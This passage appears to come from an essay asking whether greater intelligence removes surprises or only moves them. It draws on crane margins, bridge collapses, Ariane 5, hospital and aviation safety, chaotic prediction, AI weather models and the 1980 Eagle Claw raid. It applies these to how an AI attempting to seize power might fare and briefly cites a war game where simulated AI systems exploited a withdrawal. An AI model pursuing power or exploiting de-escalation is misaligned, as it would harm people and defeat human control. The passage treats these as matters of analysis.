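This argument doesn't establish how much skill extra intelligence adds, which varies from task to task. In the two mountain passes example, it adds none. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* makes the related point that intelligence has diminishing returns in chaotic systems but is still useful. The Gulf War shows what a large lead can do, but the coalition also had much better equipment, so we can't tell from its victory what better thinking alone would have achieved.

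Direct estimates for particular technologies are rare. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) argues that people have thought hard about how capable AI might become but hardly at all about how difficult it would be to build what they expect it to build. It proposes choosing one technology, specifying how many AI workers there are and what machines they can use, and estimating how long the work would take. Such calculations have sometimes been right long before anyone could test them. In 1903, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid fuels could carry a rocket into space and gunpowder could not, 41 years before a rocket got there. Epoch AI admits that it picked successful examples and that the failures might look much worse. It could think of only one public study that combines this kind of engineering with explicit assumptions about AI. In that study, Damon Binder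 designed a simple solar power system for an economy with plenty of robot labour and found that the system's capacity could double within weeks.

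## The case that greater intelligence moves surprises instead of removing them

A planner with a better model of the world can use it to do the same tasks more safely, or harder tasks at the same risk as before. People who think that greater intelligence mainly moves surprises expect planners to choose the harder tasks. Failures would then continue at about the old rate but occur in new places, because harder tasks usually take a planner into conditions where nobody has tested the model.

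### A margin that shrinks with the error

Suppose that a crane company has to decide how much weight its cables may carry. Its engineer's model predicts that a cable will break at 100 tonnes, and the model's errors follow a bell curve with a standard error of 10 tonnes. The company accepts a 5 percent chance that a fully loaded cable breaks, which is far too high for a real crane but easy to work with. One-twentieth of a bell curve lies more than 1.645 standard errors below the middle, so the engineer sets the limit at

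$$100 - 1.645 \times 10 \approx 83.6 \text{ tonnes}.$$

A better model then halves the standard error to 5 tonnes. The same rule now gives

$$100 - 1.645 \times 5 \approx 91.8 \text{ tonnes}.$$

The crane can lift about 8 tonnes more, but one in twenty fully loaded cables still breaks. Someone who only counted broken cables could not tell that the model had improved.

The company does not have to use the whole improvement this way. If it kept the old limit of 83.6 tonnes, the margin would be 3.29 of the new standard errors, and only about one cable in 2,000 would break.

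The thinner margin also gives less protection if the model is worse than the engineer believes. Suppose the company switches to a new supplier, and the engineer thinks the standard error for its cable is 5 tonnes when it is still 10. At a limit of 91.8 tonnes, about 21 percent of fully loaded cables will break, four times as many as the engineer expects. At the old limit, only 5 percent would have broken, so the company unknowingly gave up protection against the engineer's mistake when it raised the limit.

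### Why bridges that work lead to bridges that fail

In the crane example, the model improves. Henry Petroski, a civil engineer at Duke University, wrote about designers who mistook an absence of failures for an improvement in their models. His 2004 article in American Scientist begins with the Dee Bridge, a railway bridge in northern England made of cast-iron beams with wrought-iron trussing. At almost 100 feet, it was the longest of its type. The government inspector who passed it in 1846 disliked the design, and virtually admitted approving it because so many similar bridges seemed to be standing up well. It collapsed the next year, just after workers had added a load of gravel.

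A record of successes is weaker evidence than it looks. If 30 bridges of one type have all stood, the failure rate could still be nearly 10 percent, because at that rate 30 successes in a row would happen about one time in twenty. Even that figure applies only to bridges like the first 30, so it may not hold for the next one, which is often longer.

Designers of suspension bridges removed a safety margin step by step. John Roebling, who designed the Brooklyn Bridge, studied earlier suspension bridges that had failed and added diagonal stay cables to hold the roadway steady in wind. Later designers thought the stays were unnecessary. The Williamsburg Bridge of 1903 had none, but it still had an extremely deep truss, according to NASA (2013), and for two decades spans grew only slowly. In the 1930s roadways became much shallower and narrower, and some of them began to move in the wind. Engineers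 added cables to these bridges but did not agree on where to put them. In 1940 the Tacoma Narrows Bridge, then the third-longest suspended span, collapsed in a wind of 42 miles per hour because of an aerodynamic effect its designers had not considered.

Paul Sibly, in a 1977 doctoral thesis, and his adviser A. C. Walker offered a general explanation. The engineers had made their bridges as strong as the accepted method required, but a bridge of a new size or shape behaved in a way the method didn't cover. By then the profession had forgotten what the method was based on and where it stopped being valid.

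Sibly and Walker also noticed that major bridge failures came about 30 years apart. The Dee bridge failed in 1847, the Tay Bridge in Scotland in 1879, the Quebec Bridge in 1907 and Tacoma Narrows in 1940. In 1970 two steel box-girder bridges fell during construction, at Milford Haven in Wales and in Melbourne. The gaps of 32, 28, 33 and 30 years are strikingly regular, but there are only four of them. Sibly had picked out four types of large metal bridge that ended in dramatic collapses, and the list leaves out other failures, such as early suspension bridges that fell under marching soldiers. Sibly and Walker admitted that the interval might be a coincidence, but they also suggested that one generation of engineers might fail to pass on its knowledge to the next.

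Two of the cases don't fit the explanation very well. None of the Tay Bridge's individual spans was longer than engineers were used to, and its designer had assumed barely a fifth of the wind force that may have struck it. The Quebec Bridge did have a record span, but the man effectively in charge never visited the site.

The pattern also failed its one real test. In the early 1990s Petroski speculated that another major failure might come around 2000, most likely in a cable-stayed bridge. No completed cable-stayed bridge had collapsed by 2004, and he instead counted two footbridges, in Paris and London, which the authorities had closed within days of opening because they swayed so much. AISC (2006) lists footbridges among the types the pattern would have put at risk, but the swaying was well known by then. After a road bridge collapsed in Minneapolis in 2007, Petroski told Discover that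 2007 "might still be in the range", which makes the forecast very hard to refute, since either the footbridges or the collapse could confirm it.

Bridge building could still be getting safer even if major failures came in a perfectly regular cycle. Utne Reader's *"Good Enough" Bridges Aren't Good Enough* argues that one major failure every thirty years does not reflect badly on engineers. If engineers built more bridges each generation, a constant number of failures per generation would mean a falling risk per bridge.

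The footbridges are better evidence for the mechanism than for the timing. Designers had treated walkers as a light load that pushes downwards. But walkers also push sideways, at half the rate of their footsteps, which was close to the rate at which these two bridges naturally swayed. Once a bridge began to move, people fell into step to keep their balance, which made it move more. The Paris bridge had passed a test in which 150 people danced on it to a beat chosen to reveal such problems, but it swayed by two centimetres on its opening day.

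### Ariane 5's first flight

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds after launch. The inquiry board traced the failure to software that had worked well on the previous rocket, Ariane 4, and found no part that had worn out or broken (Lions 1996, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*).

The software ran in the unit that measures the rocket's position and movement. One function aligned this unit before launch and had no use afterwards. On Ariane 4, engineers had let it run for about 40 seconds into the flight so that the countdown could resume quickly after a late hold. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and didn't need this, but the project kept the function, presumably because nobody wanted to change software that worked.

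During those seconds the function calculated a number that depended on the rocket's horizontal speed and stored it in a space that could hold no value above 32,767. On Ariane 4 the number always fitted. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times faster, so the number overflowed and the unit shut itself down. The backup unit, which had identical hardware and software, had shut down for the same reason less than a tenth of a second earlier. The main computer then read an error message as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened.

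The engineers had guarded against one kind of surprise, a random hardware fault, by including a second identical unit. That was a sensible precaution, but it gave no protection against a design error that both units shared.

The engineers had also looked for this kind of error and found seven variables that might overflow. They protected four and left three unprotected, partly to keep the computer's workload below 80 percent and partly because they reasoned that the three were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. Horizontal speed, one of the three, had that margin on Ariane 4 but not on Ariane 5.

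Lions's account supports the claim that failures occur when a rocket goes beyond the range of past experience. But a more careful planner could have removed this surprise without a launch. The partners already had predictions of Ariane 5's flight path and had agreed to leave them out of the unit's specification. A ground test with a turntable and simulated signals was also feasible, and the board concluded that it would have exposed the fault.

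### Organisations that use up every improvement

Engineers write their margins down, but in a hospital or an army the margin is often just an empty bed or a rested crew, and a manager can remove it without deciding to take a risk. David Woods, who studies how people work with complex machines, calls the result the law of stretched systems. *Going solid* (Cook and Rasmussen, 2005) quotes Larry Hirschhorn's version, which says that "every system always operates at its capacity" and that people stretch any improvement to its limit as soon as it arrives.

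Woods (2002), in *Steering the Reverberations of Technology Change on Fields of Practice*, cites a history of the Gulf War by Anthony Cordesman and Abraham Wagner. Much of the equipment was supposed to make its operators' work easier, but they found that commanders almost without exception used it to demand more work, done faster and in more complicated ways. Hughes, an American attack pilot, describes the same pattern in fighter aircraft. As they became easier to fly, pilots also had to operate radar and missiles, and then guided weapons and electronic attack. More recently, in Counter-Errorism's *Episode 15*, Woods said that managers in general rarely use a new capability to lower the workload or build up a buffer.

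Cook and Rasmussen describe this effect in an American hospital. A patient at the end of an operation could not go to the recovery room because it was full. One patient there was waiting for an intensive care bed. The patient in that bed was well enough for an ordinary ward, but the ward bed was occupied by someone who was ready to go home and waiting for a relative to drive them. Keeping every bed in use was efficient, but it meant that a late car could hold up an operating theatre, which a few empty beds would have prevented.

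They also explain why such a hospital tends to stay that way. Nobody knows exactly how close it is to an accident until one happens. Staff who go slightly past the usual limit without an accident come to treat the new limit as normal. They tighten it after a painful accident, then gradually let it loosen again over a long period without one.

Jon Lindsay, a political scientist who served in the US Navy, makes a related argument about computers in war. Grossman, in *Book Review*, quotes his conclusion that "the technologies designed to reduce uncertainty become new sources of it". In Lindsay's account, an armed force first builds an orderly information system to deal with a well-defined problem. The enemy then changes its behaviour, the system no longer matches what is happening, and people in the field improvise. Their improvisations help for a time but multiply until they interfere with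 each other, so headquarters imposes order again.

Lindsay's cases are detailed but don't show how often this happens. The Royal Air Force used radar and ground observers successfully in 1940, which Lindsay attributes to a clear task that suited a centralised system. The other three cases are about American forces, and Derek Reveron, who reviewed the book in the same roundtable, regrets that they include no comparison with how the enemy handled information. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell whether the computers created more uncertainty than they removed.

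Like Watts, Gardner expects friction to last as long as humans take part in war. Hughes gives a possible example of friction that new technology could add. In a RAND war game, when a player pulled forces back to calm a crisis, the human players on both sides understood the intent, but the simulated AI systems tended to treat the withdrawal as an advantage to pursue. A war game can show that such a misunderstanding is possible, but it provides little evidence of how current systems would behave.

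### Commercial flying

Airlines are the best counterexample to the law of stretched systems. They had one fatal accident for every 3.5 million flights between 2012 and 2016, and one for every 5.6 million between 2021 and 2025, according to IATA (2026), their trade association. At the older rate, the past five years' traffic would have produced about ten fatal accidents a year, rather than the actual average of six. Meanwhile the industry kept growing, and in 2025 it carried a record of nearly 5 billion passengers, according to the United Nations aviation agency's *International Civil Aviation Organization analysis reveals major priorities for air transport safety* (2026).

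The five-year figures are more reliable than any single year's. ICAO (2025) reported that accidents on scheduled flights rose from 66 in 2023 to 95 in 2024, and the rate then fell in 2025.

Cook and Rasmussen named American commercial aviation as an industry where regulators intervene and the limits stay roughly where they are. The industry also inspects itself. Airlines on IATA's register of audited carriers had 0.98 accidents per million flights in 2025, compared with 2.55 for other airlines. The audit may not be the cause, because well-run airlines are probably more willing to have one. Still, the record shows that an industry under heavy commercial pressure can keep a good part of its improvement as safety when someone has the authority to require it.

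Aviation has new kinds of trouble too. Aircraft now rely on satellite navigation, whose signals people on the ground can jam or imitate. Between 2023 and 2025, reports to IATA of jamming rose by 67 percent and reports of false signals by 193 percent. These incidents rarely become accidents because crews have other instruments, but a pilot who navigated by radio beacon and paper chart could not have had this problem.

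### Fewer, larger or elsewhere

A surprise that has moved may also have become rarer, or bigger, and the evidence for each of these is different.

The claim that surprises occur elsewhere has the most support. It fits Tacoma Narrows, the footbridges, Ariane 5 and the false satellite signals, and it probably fits driverless cars, which can avoid ordinary human mistakes and still get stuck in situations that a person would find easy. But the claim is partly true by definition, because a failure that people have learned to expect no longer surprises them, so the next surprise has to be something else. It also gives no indication of how often surprises will occur.

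Whether surprises become fewer depends on what people do with the improvement. They became fewer in commercial flying. The crane example shows no drop, but only because the company chose a rule that holds the risk at 5 percent. Petroski's list of bridge collapses doesn't show whether surprises became fewer, because it leaves out the bridges that stood.

The claim that surprises become larger is the weakest. Cook and Rasmussen make a plausible argument for it about systems whose parts depend closely on one another. Connecting the parts saves money and prevents many small failures, but when a failure does spread, it is harder to foresee and does more damage, as in the sudden blackouts that have hit American and British power grids. Air accident figures don't establish such a trend. The Flight Safety Foundation noted that deaths rose from 296 in 2024 to 387 in 2025 although there were fewer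 fatal accidents. However, 260 of those 387 people died in a single crash, of an Air India flight in June.

### A planner that chooses its own margin

A planner that had read Petroski and Woods could decide to keep some of its improvement as a safety margin instead of using it all to increase performance. Whether it would do so depends on what it gains from performance and loses from failure.

Return to the crane, and suppose that each extra tonne on the limit is worth a fixed amount $v$ and each broken cable costs a fixed amount $C$. If the margin is $k$ standard errors of size $\sigma$, the expected gain per lift is

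$$v\,(100 - k\sigma) - C\,\Phi(-k),$$

where $\Phi(-k)$ is the chance that the cable breaks. This is largest when

$$\varphi(k) = \frac{v\sigma}{C},$$

where $\varphi$ is the height of the bell curve. If a 5 percent risk was the best choice when $\sigma$ was 10 tonnes, then halving $\sigma$ raises the best $k$ from 1.645 to about 2.02. The limit goes up to about 89.9 tonnes and the risk falls to about 2.2 percent. A planner that weighs costs in this way takes part of the improvement as performance and part as safety. Constant risk is what a fixed rule or a habit produces, and a planner is free to drop either.

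Competition can reduce that freedom. If a rival crane company lifts 91.8 tonnes, customers may not wait for one that lifts less. Commanders in the Gulf War had a similar reason to push every new device to its limit. The pressure is strongest when the two sides are close. An AI with a large lead over its opponents could keep wide margins, but if it were only slightly ahead, it might have to take the same risks as everyone else.

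The harder problem is that a planner can know its model is wrong somewhere without knowing where. It can widen its margin to allow for this, but how much extra margin it needs depends on how safe it wants to be. Suppose the crane engineer thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that the standard error is really 10 tonnes and not 5. To keep the overall risk at 5 percent, the engineer has to lower the limit by less than a tonne. To keep it at one in 2,000, the engineer has to lower the limit by more than 9 tonnes, from 83.6 to about 74.2, and nearly all of the remaining risk then comes from the possibility that the model is wrong. Greater intelligence could make that possibility less likely. It could also increase the risk if the planner uses it to search through more designs, since a wide search tends to favour designs that the model overrates.

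Extra margin also helps only against errors in quantities the planner has thought of. A thicker cable protects against weak steel from a new supplier, but a stronger hull would not have saved Ariane 5. A test under the conditions of the actual flight would have saved it. Airlines get such tests constantly, because they make nearly 40 million flights a year under similar conditions and can investigate the few that go wrong. An AI attempting to seize power would be doing something nobody had done before, and if it failed, it might not get another attempt.

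## How much uncertainty can be removed, as chaos and weather forecasting show

A planner that gets only one attempt can't learn from its own failures, so it depends heavily on prediction. How far ahead it can predict depends on how fast small errors grow. If a ship's navigator has a starting position that is wrong by 100 metres, the calculated position after a day of steady sailing will still be wrong by about 100 metres. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors grow exponentially, doubling at regular intervals.

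Suppose that the error in the first measurement is $\delta$ and grows at a rate $\lambda$, so that after a time $t$ it has become $\delta e^{\lambda t}$. The prediction stops being useful when the error reaches $\Delta$, the largest error that the planner can tolerate. That happens at the forecast horizon

$$T = \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta}.$$

The forecast horizon grows with the logarithm of measurement accuracy, so better instruments extend it only a little. If errors double every day, instruments that are twice as accurate add one day. Adding ten days takes instruments about a thousand times as accurate, and adding another ten takes a further thousandfold improvement.

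The growth rate matters more, and it varies enormously between systems. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) gives a characteristic time, $1/\lambda$, of less than a second for chaos in networks of neurons. The paper suggests at least 100,000 years for the churning of the Earth's mantle, if that motion is chaotic at all. Chaos therefore puts no practical limit on predicting the mantle's movement over a human lifetime.

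### Twelve bounces

In *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, AI Impacts researcher Jeffrey Heninger considers a ball bouncing without friction among three round disks on a flat table. The disks are arranged in a triangle. Each has a radius $R$ of 2 centimetres, and the gaps between them, $L$, are 5 centimetres. The player wants to keep the ball among the disks for as long as possible.

Imagine two balls that approach a disk on parallel paths a tiny distance $d$ apart. They hit the curved edge at slightly different points, where the surface faces in directions that differ by at least $d/R$. The bounce doubles this difference, so the balls leave at an angle of at least $2d/R$ to each other. By the time they have crossed the gap to the next disk, they are at least

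$$\frac{2L}{R}\,d = 5d$$

apart. An error the width of an atom, $10^{-10}$ metres, therefore grows to about 2.4 centimetres after 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a disk, so nobody can tell whether the ball will hit the next disk or miss it. Measuring the start a thousand times more precisely would add $\ln 1000/\ln 5$, or about four, bounces.

Heninger treats an atom's width as a limit set by quantum mechanics, because Heisenberg's uncertainty principle makes an object's velocity less certain when its position is more certain. This overstates the effect on something as heavy as a steel ball. For an 80-gram ball that takes a twentieth of a second to cross each gap, the principle alone would allow a position accurate to roughly $10^{-17}$ metres, ten million times finer than an atom's width. But that only raises the limit from 12 predictable bounces to about 22, so Heninger's argument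 still holds even though his number is too low. With a real launcher accurate to a tenth of a millimetre, about three bounces would be predictable.

In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, also for AI Impacts, Heninger and Aysja Johnson argue more generally that even a mind with unlimited computing power could not reliably make most detailed predictions about a chaotic system's future, so skills that depend on such predictions have a ceiling. Better instruments and theories could remove some of the uncertainty, but heat and quantum effects would always add more. Heninger and Johnson accept that the statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable. A forecaster who has no idea whether it will rain on 3 March next year still knows roughly how often it rains in March. But even the statistics can be unpredictable when they themselves change chaotically.

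### What a player can do about it

The writer Gwern Branwen replied that the calculation can't reveal a limit on skill because it doesn't include a player. It would support the same conclusion if the answer were 120 bounces or 1,200. Heninger notes that professionals keep the ball away from the chaotic part of the table by catching it on a flipper and sending it up ramps that return it to them. According to Branwen, nobody knows how long a skilled enough player could keep this up, and the limit may be lack of sleep.

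Branwen also argues that fast control can replace long-range prediction. The hot plasma in a fusion reactor is extremely chaotic and would escape within milliseconds, but control systems adjust quickly enough to hold it in place. These systems can be fairly simple because they act before errors grow. Chaos can also help a controller, since a small push at the right moment has a large effect later.

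Suppose that a magnet under Heninger's table corrects the ball's path after every bounce, but only to within a millimetre. On a nearly head-on path, the error grows to about 5 millimetres by the next disk. The ball still hits that disk, and the magnet then corrects its path again. These corrections could keep the ball among the disks indefinitely, whereas a ball launched to within the width of an atom lasts 12 bounces without them. The horizon formula gives a $T$ of just under two bounces when $\delta$ is 1 millimetre and $\Delta$ is 2 centimetres, so a magnet that acted only on every third bounce would lose the ball.

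Heninger has shown that nobody can predict a pinball's path for long. But he is wrong that a player who can't predict what will happen can't plan to "perform consistently well", because the professionals he describes do. Branwen has shown that an unpredictable system can still be controlled, but only if the controller can observe it and push it hard enough before the error becomes too large, as a pinball player does with flippers. No one had a way to do this with the dust storm that the American helicopters met in 1980. AI Impacts notes that people can influence the weather a little by seeding clouds, but anyone who wanted to steer it would have to adjust the treatment every day. A planner that can't control the weather has to forecast it, and meteorologists have spent decades measuring how far ahead that is possible.

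### The two-week limit

Most meteorologists have long believed that nobody can forecast the weather on a particular day more than about two weeks ahead. The two-week figure goes back to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled every five days.

In 1969 Edward Lorenz proposed a reason why even near-perfect instruments might not extend forecasts beyond a fixed limit. Small eddies in the air change faster than large weather systems, so an error in a small eddy grows quickly and then spreads to larger ones. So $\lambda$ gets bigger as the error gets smaller, and the horizon formula, which assumes a constant $\lambda$, is too optimistic. Suppose the first tenfold improvement in measurement adds four days to the forecast, the next adds two, the next one, and so on. All the improvements together would then never add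 more than eight days. Meteorologists call this the butterfly effect. Lorenz later accepted that his simple model was poor at estimating the limit, and experiments with more detailed models have since put it at about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

### A month of weather, in hindsight

*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026) gives a much longer estimate. The study used GraphCast, a Google DeepMind neural network trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather based on observations. GraphCast takes the state of the atmosphere at two moments six hours apart and calculates the state six hours after the second. For longer forecasts, it uses each result as input for the next step.

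Vonich and Hakim took two start times for every day of 2020, 732 in all. For each one they ran a forecast from the ERA5 starting conditions, compared it with the actual weather, and calculated how each number in those conditions had contributed to the error. They shifted the numbers slightly to reduce the error and ran the forecast again, repeating this many times. They began with the first two days of each forecast and lengthened the period in steps of three days until it reached 14. For 61 of the start times they continued to 32 days.

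At ten days, forecasts from the adjusted starting conditions had 86 percent less error on average than forecasts from the original ones, with individual reductions ranging from 77 to 91 percent. In the 32-day group, forecasts of the large-scale pressure pattern kept some statistically significant skill until day 33. They stayed above the usual threshold for a useful forecast, a correlation of 0.6 with the real departures from normal, until day 27.5. An ordinary forecast typically drops to that threshold on day 8 or 9, according to a guide from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), although that figure is for temperature about 1.5 kilometres up.

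The improvement was much smaller in a second model. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting conditions to Pangu-Weather, a neural network from Huawei, its average error fell by at most 21 percent, on day four, compared with 62 percent for GraphCast on the same day. Their earlier study of a single heatwave in 2021 had found similar gains in both models, which had suggested that errors in GraphCast played little part in the gains.

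These results show that starting conditions exist from which GraphCast can follow the real weather for about a month, but they don't provide a way to find those conditions in advance. Vonich and Hakim needed to know June's actual weather to adjust the starting conditions for a June forecast. Similarly, someone who films a pinball for 12 bounces could work out its starting position to within an atom's width, but only after the bounces have happened.

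Past corrections don't help much either. When Vonich and Hakim added the average correction to every forecast's starting conditions, the error fell by only 1 to 2 percent. Temperature and wind corrections also changed so much from day to day that most of the similarity was gone within a day or two, so Monday's correction would be a poor guide to Thursday's.

Precision is a further obstacle. GraphCast is itself chaotic, and the difference between two forecasts from almost identical starts doubles about once a day. Vonich and Hakim found that longer forecasts needed ever finer adjustments to the starting conditions. Beyond 14 days, 32-bit numbers gave little further improvement, and they had to switch to 64-bit numbers. Even 32-bit numbers hold about seven significant digits, which is more precise than any weather balloon's temperature reading.

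### Better starting conditions or a corrected model

The adjusted conditions may also be less accurate than they look, because a change to the starting conditions can make up for a fault in GraphCast while leaving the description of the atmosphere no better, or even worse. Similarly, a clock that gains five minutes a day will show the right time five days from now if its owner sets it 25 minutes slow today, but it will show the wrong time until then.

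To separate the two effects, Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, took 36 start times from 2017, left the starting conditions alone, and used the later weather to adjust GraphCast itself. This reduced the error over ten days by 76 percent, almost as much as the 79 percent they got by adjusting the starting conditions. A correction with only 1,536 adjustable numbers, in a network that has more than 36 million, removed 71 percent of the error at day ten. Since hindsight can repair a forecast either way, we can't tell from a successful repair which part was wrong.

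Vonich and Hakim then let the program adjust both, but it could keep a change to the starting conditions only if the change also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast. GraphCast's gain from the starting conditions alone fell from 79 to 31 percent, while Pangu-Weather's gain rose from 14 to 21 percent.

| Reduction in ten-day error from adjusted starting conditions | GraphCast | Pangu-Weather |
|---|---|---|
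| Changes only had to help GraphCast | 79% | 14% |
| Changes had to help both models | 31% | 21% |

About two-fifths of GraphCast's gain therefore passed the test, but this isn't an exact measure of how much came from a better description of the atmosphere. Both models learned from ERA5 and may share faults that the test would miss. The gains from changing the starting conditions and changing the model also can't simply be added together. Vonich and Hakim now say that the possibility of overfitting, in which a correction suits one stretch of weather and no other, "raises uncertainty" about whether the 30-day result shows a longer natural limit.

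Tiny errors also behave differently in AI weather models than in the atmosphere. In physics-based models they grow faster the smaller they are, as Lorenz expected, but in AI models they grow at the same steady rate whatever their size. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces this to training data that leave out small, fast movements. The paper tests the idea on a toy atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. A network trained on only the slow variables, sampled at widely spaced times, predicted them about seven times as accurately as a network trained on the full data.

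Pangu-Weather shows a similar pattern. The version that moves forward 24 hours at a time gives useful forecasts for 9.3 days, but the version that moves forward one hour at a time does so for only 2.0 days. Tiny errors also grow much faster in the one-hour version. Missing detail may not explain the whole difference, because the one-hour version needs 24 times as many steps, and each step can add new errors.

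This makes the 30-day result harder to interpret, because the butterfly effect might limit prediction of the real atmosphere to two or three weeks even though it doesn't limit GraphCast. Vonich and Hakim reply that they compared their forecasts with real weather, so errors in small eddies may disturb large weather patterns less than meteorologists thought. Their reply would be strong if all of the improvement came from better starting conditions, but their later experiment leaves that in doubt. The work of Hassanzadeh and colleagues suggests that models could forecast better without better instruments by learning the average effect of the small eddies instead of tracking each one.

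### What weather services have gained

ECMWF began to issue AI forecasts in February 2025, alongside those from its physics-based model. Haiden and Chevallier's *Forecast performance 2025* reports that the AI forecasts' errors are typically 5 to 15 percent lower over the first two weeks or so. Their rain forecasts are about 10 percent better, equivalent to half a day to a day of extra warning. They also predict the paths of tropical cyclones more accurately, but tend to underestimate the storms' strength. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* adds that the physics-based model is still indispensable for fine detail, because its grid squares are 9 kilometres across and the AI model's are 31.

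ECMWF's physics-based forecasts of temperature near the ground had been improving by about 1 percent a year. Haiden (2026) reports in *Medium-range forecast skill of 2m temperature in the IFS and AIFS* that the AI model added another 10 to 15 percent. That equals at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate, but the rain figures suggest that a gain of this size extends the forecast horizon by a day at most.

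The AI model starts from the same estimate of current conditions as the physics-based one, so the gain came from a better model of how weather develops. Learning more from existing records therefore removed some of the remaining uncertainty, as Yudkowsky and Soares would expect. But those records covered decades of worldwide observations, far more data than three frames of a falling apple.

Progress beyond two weeks is harder, because most of the information in the starting conditions has gone by then. Much of the remaining predictability comes from slow patterns such as the Madden–Julian Oscillation, a large pattern of tropical cloud and rain that moves slowly eastwards. ECMWF's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) describes an experimental AI model that forecasts up to six weeks ahead. It does about as well overall as the physics-based model in weeks two to six. It is clearly better at forecasting the oscillation,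 and its forecasts of the oscillation's cloud remain skilful for about eight days longer.

The forecasts for these later weeks are correspondingly vague. At the end of November the new model predicted that Christmas week would be about 1°C warmer than normal in most of Europe, which ECMWF describes as a shift in the odds and not a precise forecast. ECMWF runs a competition for AI forecasts at this range, the AI Weather Quest. After the first two rounds, it reported that forecasts made three to four weeks ahead still found it hard to beat the long-term average for the time of year. By the end of the first year more teams had beaten the average, and several of them combined AI with physics-based forecasts.

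ECMWF has published the new model's weights, so anyone with suitable computers can run it. A more intelligent planner would have an advantage over human opponents only to the extent that it could improve on the forecasts available to them. For a date a month away, that might mean knowing that a dry week is 60 percent likely when everyone else thinks it is 50 percent. An energy trader who makes hundreds of bets a year could get rich on that difference. Someone planning a single operation would gain more from being able to wait for a reliable five-day forecast of clear skies.

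## Military operations undone by breakdowns and weather

The Americans who planned Operation Eagle Claw, the 1980 hostage rescue mission in Iran, could not wait long for good weather. The operation would take two nights, so they needed about 40 hours of clear flying weather over a desert with few weather stations. They also needed some moonlight, at least nine hours of darkness, and air cool enough for loaded helicopters to take off. During May, the nights would become too short and the air too warm.

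On the evening of 24 April, the forecast showed no long stretch of poor visibility. The eight helicopters left the aircraft carrier Nimitz for Desert One, a refuelling site nearly 600 nautical miles away, where transport planes would meet them with fuel and soldiers. At least six had to be fit to fly on from there, so the plan allowed for two losses on the way, but the force lost three.

Admiral James Holloway led a review of the mission for the Joint Chiefs of Staff that summer. The reviewers interviewed the people involved and examined the maintenance records, so readers can ask whether better knowledge would have saved each lost helicopter.

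### The three lost helicopters

Helicopter 6 dropped out first. About two hours into the flight, a cockpit warning came on for low pressure in a rotor blade. The blades had hollow spars filled with pressurized nitrogen, which would escape if a spar cracked. The crew landed in the desert, checked the indicator on the blade itself, and abandoned the aircraft, following normal procedure. Another helicopter picked them up.

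A leaky valve or a bad seal can also let gas out of a blade and trigger the warning, even when the spar isn't cracked. Helicopters of this model, the RH-53D, had flown 38,216 hours by the end of 1979 without a single cracked spar. A Navy repair centre had received 43 blades because of such warnings, and all 43 had sound spars, so the chance that a warning meant a crack was probably below 7 percent. The manufacturer had calculated in 1974 that at 120 knots a blade would hold together for about 27 hours after a crack began. The US Air Force therefore let its crews fly helicopters of the same family for up to five hours after a warning, as long as they stayed at or below 130 knots. Helicopter 6 was about three hours from Desert One at 120 knots.

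The crew had some reason for caution, since related models had suffered 31 cracked spars, three of which caused crashes. But with information that already existed, they would probably have saved this helicopter. The same warning had come on during training, yet the crew took off without the figures that would have helped them judge it.

Helicopter 5 turned back four hours into the flight, after several of its flight and navigation instruments failed inside a large cloud of suspended dust. The pilot did not know that the dust ended about 25 minutes ahead, or that the sky over Desert One was clear. He later said he would probably have continued if he had known. The crew of the leading transport plane knew this, but nobody told him. At Desert One, his crew could also have replaced the failed instruments with working ones from a helicopter that was unable to continue.

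The pilot's statement is good evidence of what he would have decided, but weaker evidence of what would have happened next. He would still have had to fly for 25 minutes through thick dust without instruments he considered critical, and he might have crashed.

Helicopter 2 had a real mechanical failure. Hydraulic fluid leaked through a cracked nut, and the pump failed. The crew flew on to Desert One hoping for a repair, but there was no spare pump. Even with one, there was not enough time to fix the leak and flush the system before daylight. A mechanic might have found the crack while the helicopter was still on the carrier, but more information could not have fixed it in flight.

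The trade magazine HeliOps attributes the shortage of helicopters to bad luck with the weather and to crews who did not know the aircraft well enough to keep flying with blade or hydraulic faults. The second explanation fits Helicopter 6 better than Helicopter 2, which the reviewers considered unsafe to fly without repairs.

If either Helicopter 5 or Helicopter 6 had arrived in working order, the force would have had the six helicopters it needed. The mission might still have failed later, because the helicopters reached Desert One 50 to 85 minutes late and the plan had only about an hour to spare before dawn. The reviewers thought leaving so late could have put the force in a worse position than the abort did.

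During the withdrawal, one helicopter moved to let another refuel for the flight home and hit a transport plane full of soldiers. Both aircraft caught fire and eight men died. The survivors left in the remaining transport planes and abandoned the helicopters.

### What secrecy cost

The dust surprised every crew, although the planners had a table showing how often it occurred in each part of Iran each month. It came from a 1970 intelligence survey and had been available since December. But to keep the plan secret, the task force had separated its forecasters from its pilots, and an intelligence officer carried weather information between them. The pilots said nobody had told them about the dust. They did receive an unchecked report about Iranian radar, which contradicted the analysts' conclusions and may have influenced how high they flew. Watts's point about scattered information therefore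 applies even within a single task force.

The planners had good reason to value secrecy, because the soldiers had to reach the embassy before the captors knew they were coming. But the same concern shaped almost every other decision:

- A transport plane could have flown along the helicopters' route ahead of them and found the dust. The planners rejected this because one more aircraft might have attracted attention.
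- The helicopters kept radio silence. When the leader turned out of the dust and landed, he reached the task force commander on a special radio and received orders to continue, but the other crews could not hear this. The leader did not know whether they had flown on or gone home.
- The whole force never rehearsed together. The last test of the refuelling used two transport planes and four helicopters. On the night itself, the noise from four transports and six helicopters made it hard to talk or use a radio, and some pilots did not know who was giving them orders.
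- No independent group examined the plan for weaknesses, and the reviewers found no sign that anyone had written out the final version.

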